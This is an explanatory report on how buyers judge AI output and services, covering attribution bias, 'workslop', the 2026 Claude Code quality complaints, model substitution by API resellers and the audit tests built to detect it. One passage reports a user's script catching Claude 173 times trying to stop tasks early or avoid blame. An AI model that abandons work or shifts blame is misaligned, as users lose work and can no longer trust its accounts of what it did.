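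*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026) found no reliable penalty for crediting a story to AI among 254 readers of very short stories, all written by Claude. Stories credited to a human averaged 4.72 out of 7, and those credited to AI averaged 4.52. That gap is about 4%, so the study was probably too small to detect a penalty like the one Berg and colleagues found. Readers guessed that a story had taken 148 minutes to write when it was credited to a human and six minutes when it was credited to AI, and those who guessed a longer time tended to enjoy the story more.

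The penalty applies to pictures too. Dibia cites a study in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower on liking, beauty, novelty and meaning when they were labeled as AI-made. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) found that, without labels, people also tend to credit the pictures they like to human artists, whether or not a human made them.

People can be more lenient toward bad reasoning when they are told a human wrote it. Participants in *Label Over Logic?* (2026) rated the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. They rated the fallacious comments higher when these were labeled as human-written than when they were labeled as AI-written or had no label. Sound comments got similar ratings under every label.

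Buyers can also overvalue AI work. In *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026) sold participants stock-price forecasts from algorithms, financial experts and other participants. People offered the most for the algorithms' advice, although it performed no better than the alternatives, and the benefit didn't cover what they paid. An AI label raises the price of forecasts but lowers the ratings of poems, possibly because forecast buyers want accuracy, while poetry readers may care that a person meant the words.

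### Workslop

At work, people who receive poor AI output often have to fix it. According to Fortune, researchers at BetterUp Labs and Stanford's Social Media Lab call such output "workslop" and define it as AI-generated content that "masquerades as good work". The employer, effectively the buyer, pays once for the work and again for the time a colleague spends fixing it.

BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork. And it's costing millions* reports that 40% of full-time US desk workers surveyed in August and September 2025 said they had received workslop in the previous month. Each incident took about two hours to resolve, and the page puts the cost at $186 a month per employee and $9 million a year for a company of 10,000. Those figures are consistent only if the $186 applies to the 40% who received workslop, since $186 a month for all 10,000 employees would come to about $22 million a year.

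These are all respondents' own estimates, and BetterUp says elsewhere that employees "believe" they received workslop. To report it, they had to decide both that AI had made the work and that the work was bad. Ordinary readers are poor at telling whether AI made something, and suspecting that it did can lower their opinion of the work. The survey could easily have counted a bad memo that a colleague wrote without AI. It would also have missed any workslop polished enough to fool its recipient, so the true figure could be higher or lower than 40%.

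BetterUp also has an interest in the result, because it sells a platform that it presents as a solution. It gives the sample as 1,150 workers on one page and 1,004 on another. The complaint is believable, and managers, who see more people's work, reported it more often than other staff (54% against 38.5%). But to measure how common workslop is, experts would have to grade a sample of documents without knowing which ones AI had helped to write.

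## Whether users notice when an AI service gets worse

Unlike the Australian department, someone who uses an AI service every day can compare its work with earlier work from the same seller, which should make a drop in quality easier to spot. But the tasks change from day to day, the same model can succeed or fail at the same task by chance, and the company can change several parts of the service without changing its name or price.

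*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists some of the changes a company can make to a model already in use. The company can train the model further, replace it with a smaller imitation, or store its numbers less precisely to save money (quantisation). It can also change the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before the user's own. Other changes affect the service without altering the model. The company can shorten the model's reasoning time or delete earlier parts of a conversation that are still needed for the answer. Servers can develop faults, and a company can send some requests to a smaller model without telling anyone.

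### Claude Code in March and April 2026

Claude Code is Anthropic's program for writing software. The user describes a task, and Claude reads the project's files, edits them and runs tests, sometimes for half an hour without help. In spring 2026 users complained for about six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes the symptoms as wildly different from one user to the next. On 23 April, in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products, and found no fault in the API.

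The earliest change reduced how much Claude reasoned. Claude Code has an "effort" setting, and more effort generally gives better answers but takes longer. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium, because at high effort Claude sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort had given slightly worse results with much shorter waits on most tasks. Anthropic explained the change in a dialog box. When users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic added notices at startup and a visible effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic restored the high default on 7 April.

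It's hard to know why some users stayed. They may have preferred the speed, or they may have dismissed the notices without reading them. One programmer wrote on the forum Hacker News that they lost about a day's work because they learned of the new default only after the output "nosedived".

Anthropic made the next change on 26 March, to make it quicker and cheaper to resume a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Claude Code was supposed to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so again on every later turn. Claude worked with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools. Anthropic believes that the bug also used up subscribers' usage limits faster than normal. It fixed the bug on 10 April.

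On 16 April Anthropic added a line to the system prompt to make Claude less wordy. The line limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. It made Claude's code worse, and Anthropic removed it on 20 April.

These changes reached different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline. A user who chose high effort and always started fresh sessions would have been unaffected until 16 April. A user who kept the default effort setting and returned to old sessions would have had two problems at once between 26 March and 7 April.

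Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual complaints, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems. The deletion bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. Two unrelated experiments then helped make the bug harder for staff to notice, and they took more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic called idle sessions a "corner case", but Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on Anthropic's account, estimated that he did more of his prompting in such sessions than in new ones.

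The word limits had also passed several weeks of testing. Anthropic found the damage only when it removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a wider set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both models tested, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, though Anthropic does not say whether this means three percentage points. It gave no comparable figure for the lower effort or the deletion bug, which lasted much longer.

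Anthropic reset all subscribers' usage limits on 23 April, which gave them a new allowance but no refund. The reset did little for customers who had already left. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that some felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

Anthropic wrote in the same account that it never intentionally degrades its models. That is consistent with the rest of the account, since the model was the same at medium effort. But Anthropic knowingly accepted slightly worse answers in exchange for speed, so customers who cared only about the answers got a worse service at the same price.

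### One customer's logs

The most detailed outside evidence came from a single customer. On 2 April, Stella Laurenzo complained on Claude Code's public issue page that the tool had become unusable for complex engineering, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* also covers the complaint and Laurenzo's job at the chip maker. The complaint was based on Ben Vanik's *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), an analysis that Claude wrote from Vanik's logs of 6,852 sessions.

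Claude read 6.6 files per edit between 30 January and 12 February, and 2.0 between 8 and 23 March. The share of edits to files it had not recently read rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, and Vanik went from interrupting it 0.9 times per 1,000 actions to 5.9 times.

The timing doesn't fit Anthropic's account well. Reads per edit fell from 5.2 to 2.8 between the weeks of 9 and 16 February, more than two weeks before the default effort changed. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, who posts on Hacker News as bcherny, offered a likely reason. On 9 February, when Opus 4.6 launched, Claude Code began letting the model decide how long to reason. Cherny also wrote that Claude had done no reasoning on some turns, even at high effort. Neither point appears in Anthropic's April account, so its list of causes may be incomplete.

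However, Vanik's work also changed. In February Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time, and by early March five to ten or more, across ten projects. Working back from the percentages gives about 1,160 edits in the good period and about 14,900 in the bad one. Vanik also counted 173 occasions after 8 March when a script caught Claude trying to stop early or avoid blame, compared with none before. But Vanik built the script in response to that behaviour, so the earlier zero can't be used as a baseline.

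Vanik's report links the decline to Anthropic's decision to hide Claude's reasoning from users. Cherny replied that hiding the reasoning changed only what users see. Vanik answered that Claude still reasoned too little at maximum effort with the new reasoning mode turned off, which the changed defaults can't explain. The logs are good evidence that Claude behaved differently for Vanik from mid-February, but they don't show why.

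### How many tasks it takes to see a drop

Suppose a model completes 80% of a user's tasks, and a change to the service lowers that to 77%. The user counts successes before and after and wants to know whether the difference is real. The usual formula for the number of tasks needed in each period is:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the old and new success rates. Setting z₁ to 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when nothing has changed, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from p₁ to p₂. For a fall from 80% to 77%, n is 7.85 × (0.160 + 0.177) ÷ 0.0009, or about 2,900 tasks before the fall and 2,900 after it. The formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates, so detecting a small fall takes a very large number of tasks.

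| Success rate falls from 80% to | Tasks needed in each period | Working days in each period, at ten tasks a day |
|---|---|---|
| 79% | 25,600 | 2,560 |
| 77% | 2,900 | 290 |
| 75% | 1,090 | 109 |
| 70% | 290 | 29 |
| 60% | 80 | 8 |

A single user could confirm a fall to 60% in under two weeks, but would need more than a year of records from both before and after the drop to confirm a fall to 77%. Anthropic's lower default lasted 34 days, the deletion bug lasted 15 days, and the word limits lasted four days.

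A thousand users who each did ten tasks a day would complete 2,900 tasks in about seven hours. But somebody would have to collect the results, and all the users would have to count success the same way. Each customer knows which answers failed but has too few answers to detect a drop in quality, while the provider has plenty of requests but often doesn't know which ones failed.

Running the same tasks on both versions makes a difference in quality easier to detect, as it did for the accountants comparing two LLMs. It helps most when few results differ. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model compressed to run more cheaply, where about 10% of results change. At that rate, about 870 tasks would be enough to detect a three-point fall. The advantage disappears if success on each task is purely random, because the results then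 differ on about a third of tasks even when little has changed.

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon could confidently detect drops of 0.3% using large test sets. So a provider can measure changes too small for its customers to notice, provided the test tasks use the part of the service that changed. A test that always starts a new session will miss a bug that only affects resumed sessions, however many tasks it includes.

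### The faults of 2025

Anthropic had a similar problem the previous summer. Its September 2025 report, *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describes faults in the servers that ran its models.

From 5 August, Anthropic sent about 0.8% of requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers configured for much longer inputs, and these servers gave worse answers. A routine change on 29 August made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of requests. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same servers, so some users had one bad answer after another while others had none.

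On 25 August a faulty server setting began inserting stray characters, such as Thai in the middle of an English reply. A third fault, in the software that picks each next word, sometimes excluded the most likely word.

The sample-size formula helps explain why averages were little help. Suppose that being sent to the wrong server cut a request's chance of success from 80% to 60%. With 0.8% of requests affected, overall success would fall only to 79.84%, and confirming that drop would take about 980,000 tasks in each period. With 16% affected, it would take about 2,600. But a user who finds Thai in an English answer can tell from that one example that something is wrong, because a working service almost never does that. Users are far more likely to notice an odd symptom like this than a slightly lower success rate.

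Anthropic wrote that its tests missed the problems partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. It promised more sensitive tests, and continuous ones on the systems customers use. About six months later, its tests missed another set of problems. These were mostly in the program around the model, not in the servers, so better server tests might not have caught them. In both cases, Anthropic credited users' specific reports with helping it find the causes.

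xAI has made narrower disclosures. According to Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, the version of its chatbot Grok on the social network X ran with altered system prompts in three incidents in 2025. xAI blamed rogue employees for two of them and a bad update for the third. It would be a mistake to rank companies by how many faults they admit, because one that never publishes an account like Anthropic's would come out best.

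### False alarms

The complaints about Claude Code had real causes, but people would complain even about a service that never changed. Suppose 1,000 users of such a service each compare this month with last month, using the 5% standard above. About 50 will find a "significant" change, and about 25 of them will find a decline. If those 25 post their results and the other 975 don't, readers will see a lot of apparently independent evidence of decline.

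Comparing many slices of the data can also make chance differences look like real patterns. Vanik's report tested a popular theory that Claude gets worse during American working hours. Contrary to the theory, Claude's estimated reasoning in the later period was 17.7% shorter outside those hours. The report then compared individual hours and concluded that reasoning probably varied with the load on Anthropic's servers. It cited an 8.8-fold range between the best and worst hours, but the best hour, 1 a.m., had only 13 samples.

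Users also tend to give a tool harder work as they come to trust it, and may then blame the tool when more of the work fails. Vanik's move to many simultaneous sessions could have had some of this effect.

A change in a model's behaviour can look like a loss of ability. In 2023 Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of the models behind ChatGPT and found large differences on several tasks, which many people took as proof that GPT-4 had got worse. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that the tests had mostly measured changes in behaviour. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test counted the code as broken because it wouldn't run with those marks. Every number in the test of recognising primes was prime, so a model that switched from usually answering "yes" to usually answering "no" seemed to have lost the ability. The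 formatting change would still have caused problems for customers whose software ran the code directly.

Rising expectations are harder to rule out, because users can't feel their own expectations rise. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured them using 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models. The votes ran from May 2023 to August 2024 and covered pairs of models whose versions never changed. For the same pair, the share of voters who answered "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a starting percentage in the teens. Fourteen pairs had enough votes in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose in every one, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

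Harder questions don't seem to explain much of the rise. It was 1.30 points a month even on easy, single-question English prompts, and it also appeared when the same voter judged the same pair again more than a month later. The study identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" could be a whole office. The data don't include the text of the questions, so what people asked may have changed in some subtle way. Voters in 2024 preferred the stronger model about as often at the end of the period as at the start, which suggests that their standard for an acceptable answer changed while their judgment of which answer was better did not. A subscriber who feels that a service has got worse is relying on that standard.

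Users can also complain when a new model is released. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) found that the share of Reddit discussion saying performance had declined rose by 9.3 percentage points after OpenAI released GPT-5. Frustration about removed features rose by 6.8 points, so some of these users may have been more upset about losing the old product than about getting less accurate answers.

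### Independent trackers

Outsiders now try to settle these arguments by running the same tasks repeatedly. MarginLab runs 50 a day with Claude Code. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, the smallest change it can flag is about 13.8 percentage points with one day's 50 tasks, 4.8 with a week's 350 and 2.3 with four weeks' 1,400. The 13.8 is close to the ordinary margin of error for 50 tasks, so the tracker would probably miss a real fall of that size about half the time. It would almost certainly miss a three-point fall that lasted four days, as the one from the word limits may have done.

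In *I tracked Claude Code and Codex pass-rates for 95 days*, Brown measured how often Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex succeeded on a set of real coding tasks. Claude Code's success rate rose from about 54% with Opus 4.6 to about 65% with Opus 4.7, then fell to about 52% in the last week. Brown calls that fall statistically significant. But in 95 daily checks at the 5% level, about five would look significant by chance, and Brown doesn't give the number of tasks per day. Brown also sells access to more than 20 models and presents switching between them as the remedy. The advice not to trust a single bad day is still sound.

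Checking whether a model has changed is much cheaper than checking whether it has got worse. An LLM writes by giving each possible next word a probability, and some APIs report the most likely candidates with their probabilities. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and check whether the average probabilities have shifted. In tests on small models, this check could detect a single step of further training. Running it hourly costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 for a method that asks 100 algebra questions each time. The researchers monitored 189 API connections from ten providers for more than four months and found 37 likely changes.

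The method can't distinguish whether a likely change is an improvement, a decline or a new set of chips, so the customer could use it only to decide when to rerun a proper test. Only 23% of the working connections on OpenRouter, a large marketplace for models, provided the probabilities it needs. It would also have missed the Claude Code problems of 2026, because they arose in the product subscribers used, while the underlying API worked normally.

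## Whether the buyer gets the model that was paid for

A Claude Code subscriber deals directly with the company that made the model, but many customers reach a model through one or more other companies, any of which could pass the request to a different model. Serving a cheaper or altered model under the advertised model's name is called model substitution. The customer sends a model's name and a question and gets text back, and nothing in that exchange proves which model wrote the text.

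### From developer to customer

Some developers, such as Meta with its Llama models, publish the weights of the models they train, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. Any company with enough computing power can then host the model and sell access to it. Others, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their main models private and sell access themselves or through large cloud companies. Marketplaces such as OpenRouter route customers' requests to dozens of hosts. Resellers buy access from other sellers and resell it, sometimes in countries the developer doesn't serve.

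A host can run a compressed copy of the model the buyer paid for, or a smaller model. A marketplace can unknowingly route requests to such a host. A reseller can send all requests to a different model, or only one in ten, which is harder to detect. The savings can be large. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded March 2026 prices of $5 per million input tokens for Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.05 for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. A host can also swap models without intending to cheat, for example when it reroutes requests because one model is overloaded, but the customer still doesn't get what they paid for.

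Quantisation compresses a model by rounding its weights, much as 3.14159 can be rounded to 3.14. A model with 70 billion weights fills about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 35 gigabytes at four bits, so it needs fewer chips. The loss of quality is often small. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compared several models with their 8-bit copies. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test and its copy scored 77.8%. The loss was larger for the much smaller Llama 3 8B, which scored 20.4% on a mathematics test while its copy scored 15.2%.

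Hosts can legitimately save money by compressing a model if they tell their customers. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) audited nine hosts of Llama models in the summer of 2024. Only one, Together.ai, disclosed that it used quantisation, a form of compression.

### Seventeen unofficial resellers

The best-known audit of resellers is *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). It covers "shadow APIs", services that sell access to private models, get round the developers' regional restrictions and don't document where requests go. To find them, the researchers started with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of these, 92 used an LLM through an API, and 21 of those used a shadow API. The researchers then searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for other projects that called the same addresses, and repeated the search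 until no new services turned up.

The researchers identified 17 services that had been used in 187 research papers, 116 of which had been accepted by peer-reviewed conferences or journals. The customers included scientists who may never have tested the model they published results about. People who did not clearly identify themselves ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services have since closed.

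The researchers chose three resellers that were popular, accessible and sold the models they needed. They tested eight models at each and ran the same questions through the official APIs. The most alarming result was for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash, which answered 83.82% of medical exam questions correctly through the official API but only about 37% through each of the three resellers. On legal questions, it scored 40 to 43 percentage points lower through the resellers.

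The audit also used LLMmap, a tool that sends a fixed set of questions and compares the replies with those of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints, the replies matched a different model from the one advertised. At another three, the replies matched the advertised model, but only loosely.

Gemini-2.5-flash passed the identity test at all three resellers, so these two results do not show that the resellers had swapped it for a worse model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model with its reasoning switched off or sharply reduced, and they mention that shortened inputs or wrong settings could also produce bad answers. All three resellers scored within one percentage point of each other on the medical questions, which suggests a common cause, but the researchers could not identify it from the audit.

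The 11 mismatches also vary in how strongly they suggest cheating. In four of them, the tool matched the product to a newer or larger model than the one advertised, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, and a reseller would have little reason to make that substitution. At two resellers, the model sold as GPT-5 matched GLM-4-9B, a small open model, but scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on a competition mathematics test. Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, scored 3.33% on that test, so GLM-4-9B probably didn't write those answers and the tool may have identified the wrong model. The evidence is stronger for DeepSeek-Reasoner at one reseller, because it matched DeepSeek's cheaper non-reasoning mode and its mathematics score fell by 38.89 points.

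Zhang and colleagues write that a fingerprint match is evidence of model substitution but doesn't prove it or show intent. Their results cover three services between September and December 2025, not the other 14.

It is also unclear how often LLMmap raises false alarms. In Zhang's own check, it wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and correctly identified all eight official endpoints. When Fang and colleagues tested it, it wrongly flagged 5 of 16 honest endpoints, and 19 of 30 honest set-ups with a range of ordinary prompts and settings. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method, so they had a reason to find fault. Still, at a false-alarm rate of 5 in 16, seven or eight of 24 honest endpoints would fail. Some substitution very probably took place at these resellers, but 45.83% is a poor estimate of how much.

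### Comparing answers with a trusted copy

The most direct check is to give the same prompts to the seller's model and a trusted copy, then compare the answers. LLMs choose their words partly at random, so even identical models can give different answers. Gao and colleagues therefore collected about ten answers from each source to each of 20 to 25 prompts and counted how often two answers had the same character in the same position. If the models are the same, the seller's answers should resemble the trusted ones as closely as the trusted ones resemble each other. The test flagged 11 of 31 Llama endpoints and cost less than $1 per audit. All of Together.ai's endpoints passed. The paper discloses that Percy Liang, one of its authors, is a co-founder of Together.

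To run the test, the buyer needs a trusted source of answers, which usually means published weights and a computer able to run them. The test is poor at catching a seller who substitutes only occasionally. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when a compressed copy supplied a fifth of the answers. It can also flag trivial differences. It flagged the Mistral model hosted by Hugging Face in every trial, until Zhu, Ye and colleagues noticed that the service was dropping a space at the start of each answer (*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, 2025).

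Zhu's own test works as follows:

1. Send the seller 100 ordinary questions, once each.
2. Generate 100 answers to each question with a trusted copy.
3. Score every answer by how predictable its words are to the trusted copy.
4. Find where the seller's answer ranks among the 100 trusted ones.

If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from bottom to top. If too many bunch together, the seller is probably running a different model. The buyer pays the seller very little, since each answer is at most 30 tokens long, but has to generate 10,000 answers on their own hardware. The questions look like normal traffic, so a seller can't easily pick them out for special treatment. The test caught 4-bit copies fairly often but mostly missed 8-bit ones. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) likewise found that whether an audit can detect compression depends on the model and the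 questions.

A deeper problem for both tests is that honest hosts run the same model differently. They vary in how random they make its answers, how strongly they discourage repetition, and what standing instructions they add. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, adjusted both tests so that these differences wouldn't cause false alarms. The adjusted tests caught none of the simulated sellers who used another model for 10% of 200 requests.

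Mei and colleagues, at the company TokenRhythm, propose a test that first adjusts for any shift affecting all the answers, then counts the individual answers that still look unusual. It detected substitution in 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 combinations of model and settings, for less than 16 cents in API charges. The false alarm rate was below 7% at each of 26 endpoints with no substitution. But the test almost never detected the previous release of the same model when that release came from the developer's own platform and gave long answers. It still requires published weights, so buyers of Claude or GPT-6 can't use it.

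### Fingerprints

A fingerprint test needs only access to a source the buyer trusts, such as the developer's own API, so it also works for private models. *One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) uses questions with one-word answers. LLMs asked to choose at random tend to favour certain answers, and these differ from model to model. When Bruckner asked for a random number between 1 and 100, Qwen3-Max answered 42 all 30 times, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner collected answers to ten such tasks in four languages from 165 models.

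With all 40 combinations of task and language, the test can be set so that it wrongly rejects 7.3% of genuine models and wrongly accepts 7.3% of false ones. If a buyer checks 100 endpoints and ten are false, the test will catch about nine of the ten but also flag about seven of the 90 genuine ones, so a flag is only a reason to investigate. A smaller version with 240 requests costs between a few hundredths of a cent and a few cents.

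Bruckner had to leave out models whose reasoning cannot be turned off, because the test depends on the first word of the output. The fingerprint also changes when the developer updates the model, so the buyer must keep collecting new reference answers. In 10 of 34 comparisons between two hosts of the same model, the answers differed more than those of the most similar pairs of different models. Bruckner reports these differences as statistical oddities and lists innocent explanations, such as updated weights or permitted compression.

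Fang and colleagues ask the model about obscure numerical facts, chosen so that the genuine model gives the same answer every time, even if the answer is wrong. Another model is unlikely to make all the same mistakes. Their test raised no false alarms at 16 endpoints serving the genuine model, and it detected all 155 substitutions by a model from the same or a cheaper price tier. Checking GPT-6 Astra costs about $0.67, not counting the work of collecting the questions.

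Fang and colleagues also tried their test on real resellers. It flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, though two of the seven were borderline. The flagged endpoints were spread across six platforms, and six of the seven endpoints sold Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged five of the seven cheap versions and one of the seven more expensive ones. These results suggest that an unusually cheap offer deserves suspicion. Zhang and colleagues had concluded that price is no guide at all, because they found no link between a reseller's price and its loss of accuracy, but their 24 endpoints were too few to support such a strong conclusion. Fang and colleagues don't claim to know why the flagged endpoints differed.

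A determined seller may be able to imitate a fingerprint, so passing one of these tests is not proof of honesty.

### Benchmark scores and token probabilities

A buyer can also give the model a benchmark, a standard set of questions with known answers, and compare its score with the official model's. This needs no special software, though it costs more than a fingerprint. Zhang and colleagues put the cost of running GPT-5 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, at $14.84 at official prices.

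The Llama 3 70B scores suggest that benchmarks miss most compression, and the choice of questions matters a lot. One reseller's "GPT-4o-mini" resembled Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 42.93% on GPQA, close to the real GPT-4o-mini's 44.61%. On competition mathematics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33%, compared with 14.44% for GPT-4o-mini. Private questions are safer because a seller can recognise a famous benchmark and treat it differently from ordinary work.

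However, only the benchmarks showed how badly Gemini-2.5-flash was performing. Most buyers care more about right answers than about which model gave them, so a test built from their own work is probably their most useful check, though it can't show who is responsible for poor results.

If an API reports token probabilities, a buyer can also compare them with those from a trusted copy of the developer's published weights. The two sets should nearly match, wherever the weights run. This check costs little per question, and Cai and colleagues considered it the strongest of the software checks. But many sellers don't provide the probabilities. In March 2025, OpenAI's API gave them for the top 20 candidates for each word, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock gave none. Different chips and software also produce slightly different probabilities from identical weights, which can hide a small change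 to the model or be mistaken for one.

The first version of *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, by Cai and colleagues, called for better software tests as well as secure hardware. A later version calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable", because text comparisons need many requests and miss subtle changes, while ordinary variation between servers makes the probability checks unreliable. Some of the 2026 tests do better than the ones Cai and colleagues examined, especially at detecting a completely different model, but light compression and occasional substitution of a closely related model are still hard to detect.

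### Hardware that reports which model ran

Alternatively, the host's chip can provide evidence of which model is loaded. A trusted execution environment is an area of a processor that the host's other software can't read or alter. The chip can issue a signed statement, called an attestation, identifying the program and weights loaded there. The customer compares the statement with the known identifiers of the genuine model. Recent Nvidia chips support this.

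Cai and colleagues measured how much sealing slows Llama 3 8B on one chip. With 64 requests at a time, the sealed version produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%. With a single request, the loss was about 15%. A busy host would mostly be handling many requests at once, so the slowdown is a weak reason to refuse.

Buyers can't set up this attestation themselves. The host has to offer it, the developer has to provide a way to identify the genuine weights, and everybody has to trust the chip maker. A reseller that forwards requests to another host would have to pass on that host's attestation. Attestation also doesn't measure the quality of the answers. If the developer itself makes the product worse, the attestation will still correctly show that the official version ran.

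Cryptographic proofs could in principle verify which model was used without a trusted chip, but they are far too slow. Gao and colleagues cite a system that took 41 minutes to produce a proof for one prediction by a small image model.

### Tokens the buyer cannot count

A customer who gets the right model may still not know how much output they are paying for. The bill usually includes hidden reasoning tokens, and the customer sees at most a summary of them. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a request that used 2,624 reasoning tokens. According to *CoIn* (2025), these hidden tokens often account for most of the bill.

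A provider could report tokens that the model never produced, which is overcharging. It could also make the model reason for longer than the question needs, which is overtreatment, and an accurate token count wouldn't reveal this. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) therefore argues that an audit should check whether the hidden tokens contributed to the answer as well as how many there were. This research is about what providers could do and is not evidence that any of them does it.

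*CoIn* proposes having an independent auditor check token counts, and its method detected up to 94.7% of inflated counts in experiments. *Token Inflation* gives less reason for optimism, because the existing audits it examines rely on records that the provider supplies. Customers can still divide their total bill by the number of tasks completed satisfactorily and compare providers on that figure, without relying on reported token counts.

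## How hidden quality can drive good sellers out

A host that runs a full model has higher costs than one that runs a compressed copy under the same name. If customers can't tell the two apart, they will pay both hosts the same price. Akerlof explained in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) how this can put the better seller out of business.

### The argument step by step

Akerlof's example was about cars, but the same proportions work for market reports. Suppose 1,000 consultants each offer one report. Production costs are spread evenly between $0 and $1,000, and the reports that cost more to produce are better. Each report is worth one and a half times its cost to a buyer, so every report is worth producing. Each consultant knows how good their own report is, but buyers know only the average quality.

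1. The average report costs $500 and is worth $750 to a buyer, so buyers will pay up to $750.
2. The 250 consultants whose reports cost more than $750 would lose money at that price, so they leave.
3. The remaining reports cost $375 on average and are worth $562.50, so buyers now pay no more than that.
4. Consultants whose reports cost more than $562.50 leave, and the price falls to about $422.

The price falls by a quarter each time, and the tenth price is about $56. No price above zero is stable, because at any price *p* the reports still on offer cost *p*/2 on average and are worth only ¾*p* to buyers. The rounds only illustrate this, since buyers who worked it out beforehand would refuse to buy from the start.

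If buyers could see quality, the 1,000 sales would create $250,000 of value. When quality is hidden, all of that value is lost, even though nobody has been cheated. Akerlof similarly argued that the cost of dishonesty includes the legitimate business it drives away as well as the money buyers lose.

Sometimes only part of the market collapses. *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure* (Autor, 2004) gives an example with two kinds of used car. A good car is worth $2,000 to buyers and $1,600 to its owner, while a lemon is worth $1,000 to buyers and $800 to its owner. When 40% of the cars are lemons, the average car is worth $1,600 to buyers, which is just enough for owners of good cars to sell. When half are lemons, buyers will pay at most $1,500, so owners of good cars won't sell and only lemons are traded.

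A minimum standard can also stop the fall. *Adverse Selection with Quality Variance* (Zhang, Zhou and Sun, 2026) models buyers who will pay a fixed multiple of average quality, with quality measured in money. If quality can be as low as zero, that multiple has to be more than two to prevent a complete collapse. If the minimum is above zero, any multiple above one will keep average quality above the minimum. The price in the example of the reports would settle at $600 if costs ran from $200 to $1,000. The market would survive, but the better half of the consultants would still leave.

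### What the argument needs

Several conditions have to hold together:

- Quality varies, and good work costs more to supply than bad work.
- Sellers know how good their own work is, and buyers can't tell before they pay.
- Good sellers have no cheap and believable way to prove their quality, so good and bad work sell at the same price.
- Buyers have a roughly correct idea of average quality and pay less when it falls.
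- Sellers can leave, and the price of average work doesn't cover the cost of good work.
- Buyers value good work at more than it costs. Otherwise its disappearance would be no loss.

Used cars still sell, as Akerlof expected. He listed guarantees, brand names, chains and professional licences as institutions that counteract the problem.

A trusted test can reverse the spiral. Autor describes how the owners of the best goods would pay for an appraisal. Buyers would then think less of goods without one, which would give the owners of the next-best goods a reason to get one too. With Autor's proportions, a $50 test would make it worthwhile to sell every report that costs at least $100 to produce. The cheapest 100 reports would stay unsold, because the test would cost more than their sellers could gain from the sale.

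### An experiment with AI lemons

Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, built a market for AI systems, some of which were low-quality. Each of the 330 people they recruited online made 30 decisions: ten about whether a picture of skin showed cancer, ten about loan applications, and ten about whether a hotel review was genuine. Participants could make each decision themselves or delegate it to one of ten simulated AI systems. A right answer earned 30 coins, and participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right. The researchers replaced all ten systems after each decision, so nobody could find a good one and stick with it.

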